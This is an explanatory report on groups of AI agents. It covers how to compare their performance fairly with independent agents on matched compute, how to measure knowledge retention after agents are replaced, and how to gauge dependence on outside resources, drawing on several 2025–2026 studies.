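# Groups of AI agents: collective performance, lasting knowledge and dependence on outside resources

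## What are the three questions, and how could each be answered?

A group of AI agents is a set of programs, each built around a language model, that work with one another's output. Companies and researchers use groups of two or three agents to a hundred or more to write software, prove theorems and search for scientific results. Anyone who relies on such a group should be able to answer three questions. Does the group achieve more than the same agents would if they worked separately with the same resources? Does the group keep what it has learned when new members take over? How much does it depend on things that somebody else can take away? An experimenter can investigate each question by comparing two conditions.

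### Agents and their limits

A language model is a neural network trained on trillions of tokens of text to predict the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the number of tokens a model reads and writes is the usual measure of how much computation it uses. To answer a question, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far and repeats. It can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on building rockets with agents, reports that leading models have windows of between 128,000 and more than a million tokens. Information outside the window can affect the next answer only if the model learned it in training. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the quality of a response depends mainly on what the window contains.

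An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a program that executes code. The model picks a tool, receives the result and decides what to do next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents in much the same way and separates them from workflows, where a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires that an agent work with little to no human oversight, but the looser definition is enough here.

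Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) formally define the loop in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Their agent consists of a model, a set of permitted tool calls, a memory and a rule that turns the history of actions and observations into the next action. Each step adds an action and its result to the history. Once the history outgrows the context window, some of it drops out, so an agent can lose what it has learned even without being replaced.

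### Ways of arranging a group

Two or more agents form a group when at least one of them reads what another has produced. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) uses a similar definition in *PACE*, counting a system as "more agents" only if some call to the model reads the output of a separate line of work. Agents that get the same task and never see each other's work are independent, however many run at once. Kim and colleagues list "Independent" as one of their four kinds of multi-agent system, but those agents are not a group under the definition used here, because the final step only joins their separate outputs together.

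In a common arrangement, a manager agent, which most papers call an orchestrator, splits the task, hands the parts to workers and assembles their results. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) cites studies of deployed systems on one development platform, where the two most frequent designs were this one and a router that passes each request to a suitable specialist.

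Agents of equal rank can also share a message board. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave each agent its own context and sandbox (a sealed-off computer to work in), plus a forum where any agent could post or read at any time. The agents had no roles, and nobody assigned them work. They mostly posted what they had tried and how it had scored, with short tags such as WIN and FAIL. *InconLens* (2026) lists the shared message pool as one of four standard architectures.

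In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and answer again. A vote after the last round usually decides the final answer. In a chain, each agent starts from the previous agent's output. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) tests a chain with a planner, a solver, a critic and a judge that gives the final answer. A chain is most clearly a group when its steps run as separate agents with separate contexts. If every step sees everything that came before, the chain may be little more than one agent working in stages.

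Designers mix these forms, and the choice affects results. Wang and colleagues replaced their forum with a manager whose workers never heard from each other, keeping the number of agents and the working time the same. On a hydrogeology task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4 out of 100, below the average of 76.5 for teams with a forum. Workers had to wait for the manager, and findings could spread only through it. Kim and colleagues found that neither managed nor debating groups were consistently better. Managed groups scored slightly higher on financial analysis (0.631 against 0.609) but lower on a planning task set in the game Minecraft (0.282 against 0.332), where a single agent beat both. Any claim about "groups" should therefore specify the arrangement and the task.

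### Performance: the group against independent agents

Comparing a group with one agent is usually unfair, because the group has done far more work. In the tests from *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, the four-step chain makes four calls to the model in each round, as does a manager with three workers, while the single agent makes one. A single agent might also do better if it could try four times.

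The group must be compared with independent agents on matched resources, meaning that both sides get the same amount of a stated resource, such as tokens, money, time or number of agents. The experimenter then reduces the independent agents' attempts to one result. If a checker can score each attempt, the experimenter keeps the best one, a method called best-of-N. Without a checker, the experimenter usually uses a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. The coordination gain is the group's score minus the score of that result.

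In one task from Wang and colleagues, the team's advantage depended heavily on what it was compared with. Each agent had 12 hours to classify the nodes of a network, with scores out of 100. A single agent averaged 52.1 and a team of ten averaged 79.0, a difference of almost 27 points. But the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1, so about 17 of those points came from having ten attempts. The remaining 9.9 points were the coordination gain. Since both sides used ten agents for the same time, this gain most likely came from what the team's agents told each other.

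*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a related standard, under which a group shows collective intelligence when its result exceeds the best result that any member reaches alone. Applied task by task, this is close to requiring the group to beat best-of-N with a perfect checker and one attempt per member. The standard does not control for tokens or time, so a group could meet it just by working longer.

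### Persistence: the group before and after replacement

The second comparison is between a group and its own later self. The experimenter measures the group after it has learned something, replaces some or all of the members and measures again. A raw drop in score is hard to read, since even a complete newcomer can do some of the work. It helps to ask what share of the learned advantage remains:

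retention = (score after replacement − newcomers' score) ÷ (score before replacement − newcomers' score)

Newcomers are agents without access to the shared store, meaning the files, notes, logs or message boards that outlast any one agent. Suppose the group scored 80 before the change and 71 afterwards, and newcomers without the store score 50. The learned advantage was 30 points and 21 remain, so retention is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost, and 0 means that the group now does no better than newcomers without the store. Retention can be negative if the notes that new members inherit mislead them. This working measure, adopted here for clarity, is not standard, and it becomes unstable when the group had barely learned anything, because the denominator is then close to zero.

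The closest recent experiment is in Liu (2026), *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. Liu's agents played small text-based games with hidden rules, scored from 0 to 5. In one condition, a single agent played eight times and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played once each, and every agent after the first inherited a note of at most 300 characters. Liu reports the share of learning that was not passed on through the notes, which is 1 minus retention as defined here. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an agent with no information averaged 2.21, the later agents in the chain averaged 4.12, and the agent with its full history averaged 4.57 over the same stretch of play, so retention was about 0.81. This measure doesn't match the formula exactly, because Liu compares the chain with a separate agent that was never replaced and kept learning, while the formula uses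 the same group's earlier score.

Liu's design also keeps stored answers from being mistaken for lasting knowledge, as any test of retention must. Each game came in sixteen versions with the same rules but different layouts, and consecutive plays never used the same version. Replaying the winning moves from one version worked on another at most 5% of the time.

Retention also depends on the kind of replacement. The mildest kind swaps an agent for a fresh copy of the same model. The copy has the same abilities and lacks only what was in its predecessor's context, so any loss must come from what the store or the other agents failed to pass on. Liu tested this in games by giving new agents the complete record of earlier play, and they did about as well as the agent that had played the earlier games itself.

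Results are harder to interpret when a different model is swapped in, because ability and knowledge change together. Suppose the group scored 80 with the old model, whose newcomers score 50. A stronger model scores 82 with the store, but its newcomers score 75 without it. With the old newcomers as the baseline, retention is above 1, which would suggest that all the knowledge survived. Yet the store adds only 7 points for the new model, while the old group's learning had added 30. In such cases it is better to report the new model's scores with and without the store than to combine them into one ratio.

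The timing of replacement also matters. If members leave one at a time, those who remain can answer a newcomer's questions and correct its mistakes, so unwritten knowledge may spread. If all leave at once, only the store remains. A group might retain its knowledge in the first case but not the second, so a retention figure means little without the replacement schedule.

### Dependence: the group with and without a resource

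In the third comparison, the experimenter measures the group's performance with and without a resource that another party controls, such as access to a model, a cloud server, a paid tool or an account. The immediate drop shows how much the group was using the resource. The group depends on the resource only to the extent that it cannot readily get the same thing elsewhere, so the experimenter measures again after the group has had time to look for a substitute. If a group's score falls from 80 to 30 on the day it loses a search tool and climbs back to 70 within a week by using another, it used the tool heavily but depended on it only a little.

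Removing one resource at a time can also hide a dependence. If a group has two accounts that back each other up, its work stops only if both are closed. If the same company controls both, the group depends on that company even though it passed the test for each account.

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, before Kim and colleagues had run it on two of their six sets of test tasks. Those two sets therefore cover eight models instead of nine. This had little effect on the study, but a working group of agents built on that model would have lost a resource and also faced the hardest kind of replacement, in which every member changes to a different model.

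### Why the answers can come apart

A group's good performance is weak evidence that its knowledge will last. A team can solve a hard problem by discussing it on a forum and still leave nothing usable behind if the operator deletes the forum or nobody wrote down why the solution works. Liu found a similar gap in single agents. GPT-5.6 Luna learned more from its own history than GPT-6 Luna did, but it lost 48% of its gains in the notes, compared with 30% for GPT-6 Luna.

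How well a group retains knowledge is a poor guide to how much it depends on outside resources. A group may keep excellent records, train every newcomer well and still stop within the hour when one account closes. Some changes that improve retention also increase dependence. Moving all notes into a single hosted database may raise retention because newcomers can find everything in one place, but it also lets the database's owner erase all the notes.

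### Groups and societies

When groups grow large, some researchers begin to call them societies, and they disagree about when the word fits. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, propose four defining properties:

- **Individualized objectives.** Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even when these conflict with the interests of others. Traders who all want profit for themselves qualify. A planner, an executor and a reviewer who write code together do not, because they serve only the common goal.
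- **Rules and governance.** The agents act under shared constraints, with some way to settle conflicts. Agents that merely run into each other on the open internet lack this.
- **Autonomy.** The agents themselves make the decisions. Trading programs that carry out preset strategies form, at most, a society of the firms that run them.
- **Scale and complexity.** A large population interacts over a long time, and patterns arise that no single member explains. Two or three agents haggling over a price are too few.

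Lee and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete, and they think no population of agents yet meets all of it. Their hardest case is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026. It is large enough, but readers can't tell from its public posts how much human users steer the agents or whether the agents have stable aims of their own.

Li and colleagues set different criteria for a society (autonomy, scale, interactivity and observability) and judge that Moltbook, with more than two million agents, meets them all. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also calls it a society. But when Li and colleagues planted test posts on the platform, most got no reply, and they point out that agents that never read each other's posts are effectively independent. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) notes that studies of Moltbook reach opposite conclusions about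 whether anything is really happening there, and suggests that they may describe different parts of the same population.

An experimenter can make the three comparisons without deciding whether a group of agents counts as a society. A three-agent coding team is not a society by the standard of Lee and colleagues, and Moltbook is at best a partial one, but the experimenter can still score either group's performance, replace its members or cut off its access to a model.

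## How can a group be compared fairly with independent agents?

If K agents discuss a question for T rounds, they make about K × T calls to the language model. Five agents talking for three rounds make about 15 calls, compared with one for a single short attempt. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that debates in which every agent writes a message every round quickly reach hundreds of passes per model. One model could use the computation for 15 calls to answer 15 times or think for 15 times as long, so a group's beating one short attempt doesn't show that cooperation helped.

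### Turning many attempts into one result

How much a majority vote helps depends on how often the model is right. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt is correct with probability 0.6, a vote over five attempts is correct with probability 0.68. If each attempt is correct with probability 0.4, the vote does worse than one attempt, at 0.32. With more than two possible answers, a vote can help even when each attempt is correct less than half the time, as long as the correct answer is more likely than any other. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that under this condition the vote's chance of success approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows.

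Voting doesn't work for programs or proofs because two attempts are seldom identical, so experimenters who have a checker use best-of-N instead. To estimate the average best-of-N score, they can run one batch of more than N attempts and average the best score over every possible selection of N attempts from it. This takes less computation than repeatedly running N new attempts.

If five attempts score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the estimate for N = 1 is their average, 5.4. For N = 2, there are ten possible pairs. The 4 is the better score in one pair, the 5 in two, the 7 in three and the 9 in four, so the estimate is (4 + 2×5 + 3×7 + 4×9) ÷ 10 = 7.1. For N = 5, there is only one selection, with a best score of 9, so the estimate is as noisy as a single experiment. A batch should therefore be much larger than N. In general, when m scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the i-th score is the best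 in C(i − 1, N − 1) of the C(m, N) selections, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The same calculation applies when each attempt is the work of a whole team.

Best-of-N is a realistic baseline only if the agents could use the checker that picks the best attempt. They could use a test suite that comes with a programming task, but not a hidden answer key. Picking the highest score also inflates the result through luck. If six runs differ only by random noise, the highest is expected to exceed the average by about 1.27 standard deviations, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out. Scoring the chosen attempt again on fresh tests removes this inflation.

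When a task allows neither a vote nor a checker, the experimenter can use a fixed formula for textual similarity and keep the attempt that most resembles the others. Asking a language model to read all the attempts and pick one would be simpler, but that model would be reading other agents' work, so the "independent" side would become a group.

### Resources, baselines and the directional rule

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi published a set of rules for such comparisons in November 2026 under the name PACE, short for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation. An experimenter who follows them records six resources for each side:

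- thinking tokens, which the model writes while reasoning before it answers
- total tokens, both read and written, over all calls
- money
- elapsed time
- the number of independent attempts
- calls to outside tools and checkers, such as search engines and test suites

Before looking at the results, the experimenter states which resources the comparison will hold equal between the group and the independent agents. If nobody measured a resource, its entry in the record stays blank, because a zero would mean that none was used.

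PACE also sorts baselines into four kinds. The weakest is a single pass, in which the model answers once, usually taking the most probable next token at every step. A sampled baseline combines several independent attempts, but nobody has verified that it used the same resources as the group. For a matched baseline, the experimenter holds the group and the independent attempts to the same limit on a named resource, such as 10,000 thinking tokens per question. The most informative kind is a frontier, a curve showing the accuracy that independent attempts reach at many budgets. The experimenter reads off the accuracy at the budget the group used.

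Two budgets are rarely exactly equal, so PACE uses a directional rule. A gain counts only against a baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource. If a baseline used no more than the group and scored at least as well, there is no gain. Suppose a group answers 70% of questions correctly with 10,000 tokens per question. If a vote among independent agents reaches 72% with 6,000 tokens, cooperation brings no gain on this resource, since independent agents could do at least that well on the group's budget. If the vote reaches 68% with 12,000 tokens, the group has a gain over that vote. If it reaches 68% with 6,000 tokens, the result is undetermined, because nobody knows how the vote would have scored with another 4,000.

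Even a gain that counts is only over the baseline that the experimenter ran, and another way of using independent agents might have done better. Ruling out a gain is easier, because it takes only one baseline that matches the group's performance without using more resources.

### Splitting an apparent gain in two

A group's lead over a single pass mixes the effect of more computation with the effect of communication. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates them with an identity:

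group − single pass = (group − best independent result) + (best independent result − single pass)

The "best independent result" is the highest accuracy that agents without communication could reach on the group's budget. The first bracket is the coordination effect and the second is the compute effect. The identity is true by arithmetic, whatever caused the scores. In practice, nobody can observe the best independent result, so a real baseline has to stand in for it. If that baseline stayed within the group's budget, the true best is at least as high, so the first bracket, if anything, overstates the coordination effect.

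Choi and colleagues provide good data for this calculation. They ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on seven tests that included arithmetic, school mathematics, medical questions and formal logic. Five copies of a model debated each question, and a vote decided the result. The baseline was a vote over the five agents' first answers, given before any agent had read another's. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that average accuracy over the 14 combinations of model and test was 0.670 for a single run, 0.747 for the baseline vote and 0.715 for debate with two rounds of revision.

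Debate seems to add 0.045 compared with a single run. The vote alone adds 0.076, which leaves −0.031 as the effect of coordination (all three differences were computed before rounding). The vote also used fewer resources. Each agent in the debate answered three times, for 15 calls in total, and the vote needed only the first five of those calls. Under the directional rule, these averages rule out a gain from debating.

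These results are weaker evidence that debate does harm. Debate beat the vote in six of the 14 combinations, tied in one and lost in seven, with a median difference of only −0.008. Much of the average deficit comes from Qwen on arithmetic, where accuracy was 0.990 with the vote and 0.760 with debate. Without that case, the average difference is −0.016. Longer debates didn't help, though. Average accuracy was 0.695 after three rounds of revision and 0.691 after five.

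Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for every possible answer. An agent picks an answer at random in proportion to its counts, then adds one count for every answer it reads. If all the agents start with 60% of their counts on the correct answer, then on average 60% of the answers they read are correct, so the expected share stays at 60% however long they talk (a process called a martingale). This result depends on the assumption that agents tally answers without judging the arguments behind them. An agent that could recognise a correct argument would move towards the correct answer, and the same researchers improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones.

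### How many independent attempts does a debate cost?

The vote in that experiment was cheap enough to rule a gain out. To show that a debate does produce a gain, an experimenter needs a bigger baseline, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for its size. The number of independent attempts that use as many tokens as one debate is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where K is the number of agents and T the number of times each one answers, counting the first. The symbol r stands for the written share of one attempt's tokens: the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt and answer together. The first term counts the calls. The second counts the reading: in every round after the first, each of the K agents also reads K − 1 messages from the others, and each message costs a fraction r of a full attempt.

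With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate makes 10 calls and the agents read 20 messages. Reading a message counts as half an attempt, so k = 10 + 10 = 20. Counting tokens gives the same result. If the prompt and the answer each have 400 tokens, one attempt uses 800. The first round uses 5 × 800 = 4,000 tokens. In the second, every agent also reads four messages of 400 tokens, so that round uses 5 × 2,400 = 12,000. The total is 16,000 tokens, the same as 20 attempts. A five-way vote would have used a quarter of that.

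The formula assumes that agents read only the previous round's messages. If every agent rereads all earlier messages, including its own, the second term becomes ½K²T(T − 1)r, which grows with the square of the number of rounds. Five agents that answer five times with r = 0.5 then use the same budget as 150 attempts instead of 65. Real messages also vary in length, so the formula is useful for planning, but the comparison should use the logged token counts once the debate has run.

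Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such a comparison on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, using a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B that each answered three times. A single pass scored 0.408 and the debate 0.567, an apparent gain of 16 points. The debate used 19,571 tokens per question, as many as about 22 independent attempts. A vote over 16 independent attempts scored 0.581 with 13,982 tokens. The estimated coordination effect was −0.015, with a 95% interval from −0.065 to +0.035, so the results are consistent with a small benefit but not with one above 3.5 points. Adding eight more attempts per question after the planned analysis moved the estimate to −0.026.

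The same experiment included a placebo debate, in which agents read messages about a different question, cut or repeated to match the length of the real ones. It scored 0.550, only 0.017 below the real debate, so most of the debate's lead over a single pass came from something other than the content of the messages. A placebo is worth running even when a group beats its matched baseline, because reading any text and answering again can change a score.

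### Why no comparison can match everything

Groups and independent agents use resources in different proportions. Agents in a debate read a lot, while independent agents do proportionally more writing and can all run at once. If an experimenter equalises one resource, the others become unequal.

The debate above, with five agents, two rounds and 16,000 tokens, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose written tokens cost four times as much as read ones and reading takes no noticeable time.

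| Resource matched | Independent attempts allowed | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 5 | The debate uses four times the tokens and takes twice as long |
| Elapsed time, with five agents working at once | 10 | The debate uses twice the tokens |
| Money | 14 | The debate uses 43% more tokens |
| Total tokens | 20 | The independent attempts cost 43% more money |

A debate could beat the best five-way vote and lose to a vote over 20 attempts, and both reports would be accurate. The money row would also change if the provider discounted text it had already processed, because the debate's repeated prompts would be cheaper. The time taken depends on the number of machines. With 20 machines, all 20 attempts could finish in the time of one round, but with one machine they would take 20 times as long as a single attempt.

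Researchers have matched different resources when comparing groups with independent agents. Tran and Kiela matched thinking tokens, which leaves the computation used to read messages uncontrolled. Kim and colleagues set a common limit on iterations, the number of times a system may act, but one iteration can use far more tokens than another. Even when average resource use is equal, use on individual questions can differ, since a debate may stop early on easy questions and run long on hard ones. Researchers can avoid this by adding independent attempts at each question until they have used as much as the debate did on that question.

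Unequal tools can matter more than all the other differences between a group and independent agents. On a test called SMFR, a hand-built group with specialised tools answered 96.5% of questions correctly, while a five-way vote without those tools reached 57.0%. Groups designed automatically by software scored between 20.2% and 63.0%. The hand-built group's lead may come entirely from its tools and workflow, and only a test that gives independent agents the same tools could settle that.

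Experimenters also spend resources before the final test. If they try 20 group designs and report only the best, the group has more chances than the baseline to score well by luck. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated this with 20 designs, none truly better than the baseline. Without separate questions for choosing and testing a design, selection produced a false gain in 24.6% of runs. Using separate questions reduced the rate to 2.0%. The search also brought the total computation to almost six times that of the final test.

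### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used these rules to re-examine nine published studies with 516 group configurations, each a group design run on a specific model and test. Five of the studies report both a single pass and a sampled baseline, which allows 318 comparisons of a group with both. The group beat the single pass in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those (43%) it did not beat the sampled baseline. Most of these 53 leads over the single pass were small, and only 15 were larger than chance variation would readily explain.

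The table below gives the average differences, where 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy. Some groups appear in more than one row, and the last row combines the two above it.

| Baseline | Comparisons | Group minus baseline | Group ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 358 | −0.032 | 37% |
| Sampled | 360 | −0.051 | 24% |
| Matched on a named resource | 114 | −0.012 | 32% |
| Sampled or matched | 474 | −0.042 | 26% |

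In the first row, groups surprisingly did worse on average than even a single attempt. One study, by Zhang and colleagues, supplies half of those comparisons, and without it the average is −0.005. Some of that study's groups seem to have malfunctioned. AgentVerse, a group design running on a small Llama model, scored between 0.054 and 0.246 on six tests where the same model alone scored between 0.401 and 0.864. These low scores may reflect the small model's inability to operate the software more than the value of communication.

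In all eight studies with a sampled or matched baseline, the groups did worse than the baseline on average. In the ninth study, by Wunderlich and colleagues, two group designs beat a vote by an average of 0.020, but that comparison uses published cost curves and doesn't match the budget question by question. Under the directional rule, 356 of the 516 configurations showed no gain, 51 showed a gain and 109 were undetermined. The undetermined groups may have gained from cooperation, but the independent agents' budgets were too small to tell.

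The audit is better evidence about weak baselines than about groups in general. Its single author chose the first five studies without a systematic search, and six of its nine studies set out to question the benefits of groups. Two more studies with moderately positive results would make the pooled average statistically indistinguishable from zero. The source of a result also matters. The MAS-Orchestra design beat its sampled baseline by 0.089 in the paper that introduced it but trailed by 0.024 in a later study, although the two papers used different models and tests.

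The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The newest include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the tests are short-answer questions, where every agent sees the same information and voting is easy. Software and web-browsing tasks account for only 62 of the 474 comparisons with a sampled or matched baseline, and 18 of those use 20 problems each. None of the nine studies controlled elapsed time, so the audit can't show whether a group reaches a given score sooner than independent agents do.

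## Does splitting one reasoning problem among agents help?

In most of the tests in that audit, every agent could read the whole question. Tran and Kiela (2026) argue from information theory in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that, in that case, one agent should do at least as well as a group with the same thinking budget. Their argument is valid, but it assumes that the agent uses its whole context perfectly, and real models often make more mistakes as their context grows. Splitting a problem can avoid some of those mistakes, but information may be lost whenever one agent passes work to another.

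### The argument from information theory

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers. The uncertainty is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions would identify the answer. A clue that rules out two of the answers leaves 1 bit, so the clue and the answer share 1 bit of mutual information.

Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, including its own earlier reasoning, and M the messages that agents in a group pass on. The argument has three steps:

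1. The agents write M from C. They may add some randomness, but M has no other connection to Y.
2. By a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, processing cannot create information. So I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C), where I stands for mutual information.
3. An ideal reader of C therefore makes no more errors than an ideal reader of M. Someone who has C could write the same messages, apply the group's own rule for turning them into an answer, and do exactly as well as the group.

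The conclusion is about what an ideal reader could do with C. A 300-digit number contains all the information needed to determine its prime factors, yet someone who has the number may be unable to find them. When a question already contains everything needed to answer it, the difficulty is computation, and the inequality doesn't limit how much computation helps.

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, prove that communication can help even when every agent could read the whole input. They study an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. For the string 11100100, four agents take two digits each and report 0, 1, 1 and 0, where 1 means odd. Combining neighbouring reports gives 1 and 1, and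 combining those gives 0, so the number of ones is even. The time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. If agents instead read the whole string, think for an equally short time and vote, the number of voters required grows faster than any power of the length. The group saves time but not total computation, because a single agent with enough time could do the task with the same amount, up to a constant factor.

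Tran and Kiela address a different practical limit, which they call context degradation. They suppose that the single agent effectively works from a damaged version of C, with parts deleted, replaced or buried in distracting text. More damage can only make an ideal reader's task harder. But the inequality no longer determines whether the single agent or the group has the advantage, because messages written from C may preserve more about the answer than the damaged version does. They therefore expected the single agent's lead to shrink as it used the context less effectively, and expected groups to win sometimes.

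### One agent and five groups on equal budgets

To test this, Tran and Kiela used two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of "multi-hop" questions, which require chaining several facts. Finding the birthplace of a film's director, for example, means first finding out who directed it. From MuSiQue they used only four-hop questions.

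The single agent made one call with the whole thinking budget. Five kinds of group shared the same budget:

- **Sequential:** a planner lists ordered steps, a separate agent does each one, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- **Subtasks:** agents work on separate parts in parallel, and an aggregator combines the results.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the full question, and an aggregator writes the answer.
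- **Debate:** two agents answer and criticise each other, and a judge chooses.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge chooses.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two question sets.

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
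| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

The single agent had the highest average score at budgets of 500 tokens and above. Several groups nearly caught up at 10,000 tokens, but they used far more of the budget than it did. With Qwen3 on FRAMES, the single agent stopped after an average of 1,307 thinking tokens and scored 0.263, while the group with roles used 4,850 and scored 0.271.

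Debate did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, scoring 0.470 at the 5,000-token limit against the single agent's 0.419. Here too the debate used about three times as many thinking tokens, by Google's count. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering, it reached 0.455. They didn't test a vote among independent attempts, an obvious way to use the tokens the single agent left over.

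At 100 tokens, four of the five groups beat the single agent. Tran and Kiela discount this result because a model can hardly reason in so little space. Weak budget control probably also explains much of the groups' lead. The sequential group led by only about 0.02 on average on the open models, where the limit held, but by about 0.13 on the Gemini models, where the requested budget is only a guide. When Tran and Kiela requested 100 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the sequential group used 281 by Google's count and scored 0.654, while the single agent used 84 and scored 0.368.

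At large budgets, the problem was unreliable token counts. When 10,000 tokens were requested for the single agent on MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's count averaged 1,687, but the visible thinking came to only about 359. The service may count reasoning that it doesn't display. Tran and Kiela therefore matched the budgets they requested rather than the tokens used, so the Gemini results are weaker evidence about performance at equal computation than those from the open models.

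On 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 1,000-token limit, the sequential group correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong, while the single agent correctly answered 124 that the group got wrong. In 23 of those 124, the correct answer appeared in the group's reasoning but not in its final answer. The group considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates, which sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed but also led the group away from the question.

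### Damaged text and crowded contexts

Tran and Kiela then tested their prediction about degraded context, using Qwen3 on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens. The main text describes damaging the context before the model starts, but according to the appendix they damaged only the model's own thinking, just before it wrote an answer. Without damage, the single agent scored 0.260 and the sequential group 0.229. With 30% of the thinking replaced by random tokens, the single agent still led, 0.243 to 0.217. With 70% replaced, the sequential group led, 0.225 to 0.200.

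Masking 70% of the words gave the group a smaller lead, and deleting 70% left the single agent slightly ahead. Adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences never put the group ahead, although this test is probably the closest of the four to real work. The reversal under replacement may also be partly due to the experiment's design, because each agent in the group wrote a short result after its thinking had been damaged, and the next agent received that result intact.

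Messages from other agents can also take up context that an agent needs for thinking. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) study agents that must read and think within one fixed context window. Suppose the window holds 2,000 tokens, the question takes 200 and each message takes 300. In a debate among five agents, each reads four messages and has 600 tokens left for thinking, while an independent agent has 1,800. Nguyen and colleagues tested five open models on four reasoning tasks, with 980 combinations of window and group size. A majority vote matched or beat debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly ahead in 0.5%. The vote's advantage nearly disappeared when the window was large, so this problem matters less for models with long contexts.

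The results are similar when the number of calls is equal. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a team of a planner, an executor and a critic with a single agent. With equal calls, the team scored 0.015 higher, a difference well within chance (p = 0.80). When the team used two to three times the computation, it only tied with the single agent, at 0.739.

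### When each agent has part of the evidence

If agents start with different evidence, one agent's message can give another new information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers agents that share some context and also have private evidence, and proves that if the private evidence, taken together, adds no information about the answer beyond the shared context, exchanging messages can't add any either. This condition always holds when every agent receives the same prompt. Like Tran and Kiela's result, the proposition is about ideal readers, and it doesn't imply that a debate must lose to a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

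Checking agents' private evidence one piece at a time can wrongly suggest that they have nothing useful to share, so it is important to consider the evidence together. Suppose three agents each receive a random bit, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Knowing one or two of the bits leaves both answers equally likely, but knowing all three determines the answer.

Private evidence makes a gain possible, but the agents still have to share it and use it well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a Hidden Profile task, a design that the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus used with human groups in 1985. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the best of four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured a decoy, but each saw only two of the six criteria that favoured the right candidate.

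| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 0.925 | 777 |
| Vote over 5 answers, divided evidence | 0.077 | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 answers, divided evidence | 0.010 | 23,002 |
| Debate, divided evidence | 0.182 | 23,604 |
| Placebo debate, with messages about other questions | 0.248 | 34,819 |
| Random guessing | 0.250 | – |

Debate clearly beat a vote on nearly the same budget, but this isn't good evidence that the agents pooled what they knew, because voting makes little sense when most agents favour the decoy, and debate also did worse than random guessing and the placebo. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of questions. When all five agents had chosen the decoy, an agent switched only 4% of the time in the real debate but 63% of the time with placebo messages. The test used a small model on an artificial task,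 and stronger models may share evidence better.

Groups do better when the designer decides what each agent should report. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B questions such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", along with 100 or 500 facts. In one condition, they divided the facts among agents, and a manager asked all of them for one link at a time. In the other, agents read all the facts and voted. The managed group usually did better, especially on longer chains, although voting sometimes did better with four links. Tran and Kiela also used multi-hop questions, but here the agents had many facts to search through and a fixed procedure for searching them.

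### The attention tax and the handoff tax

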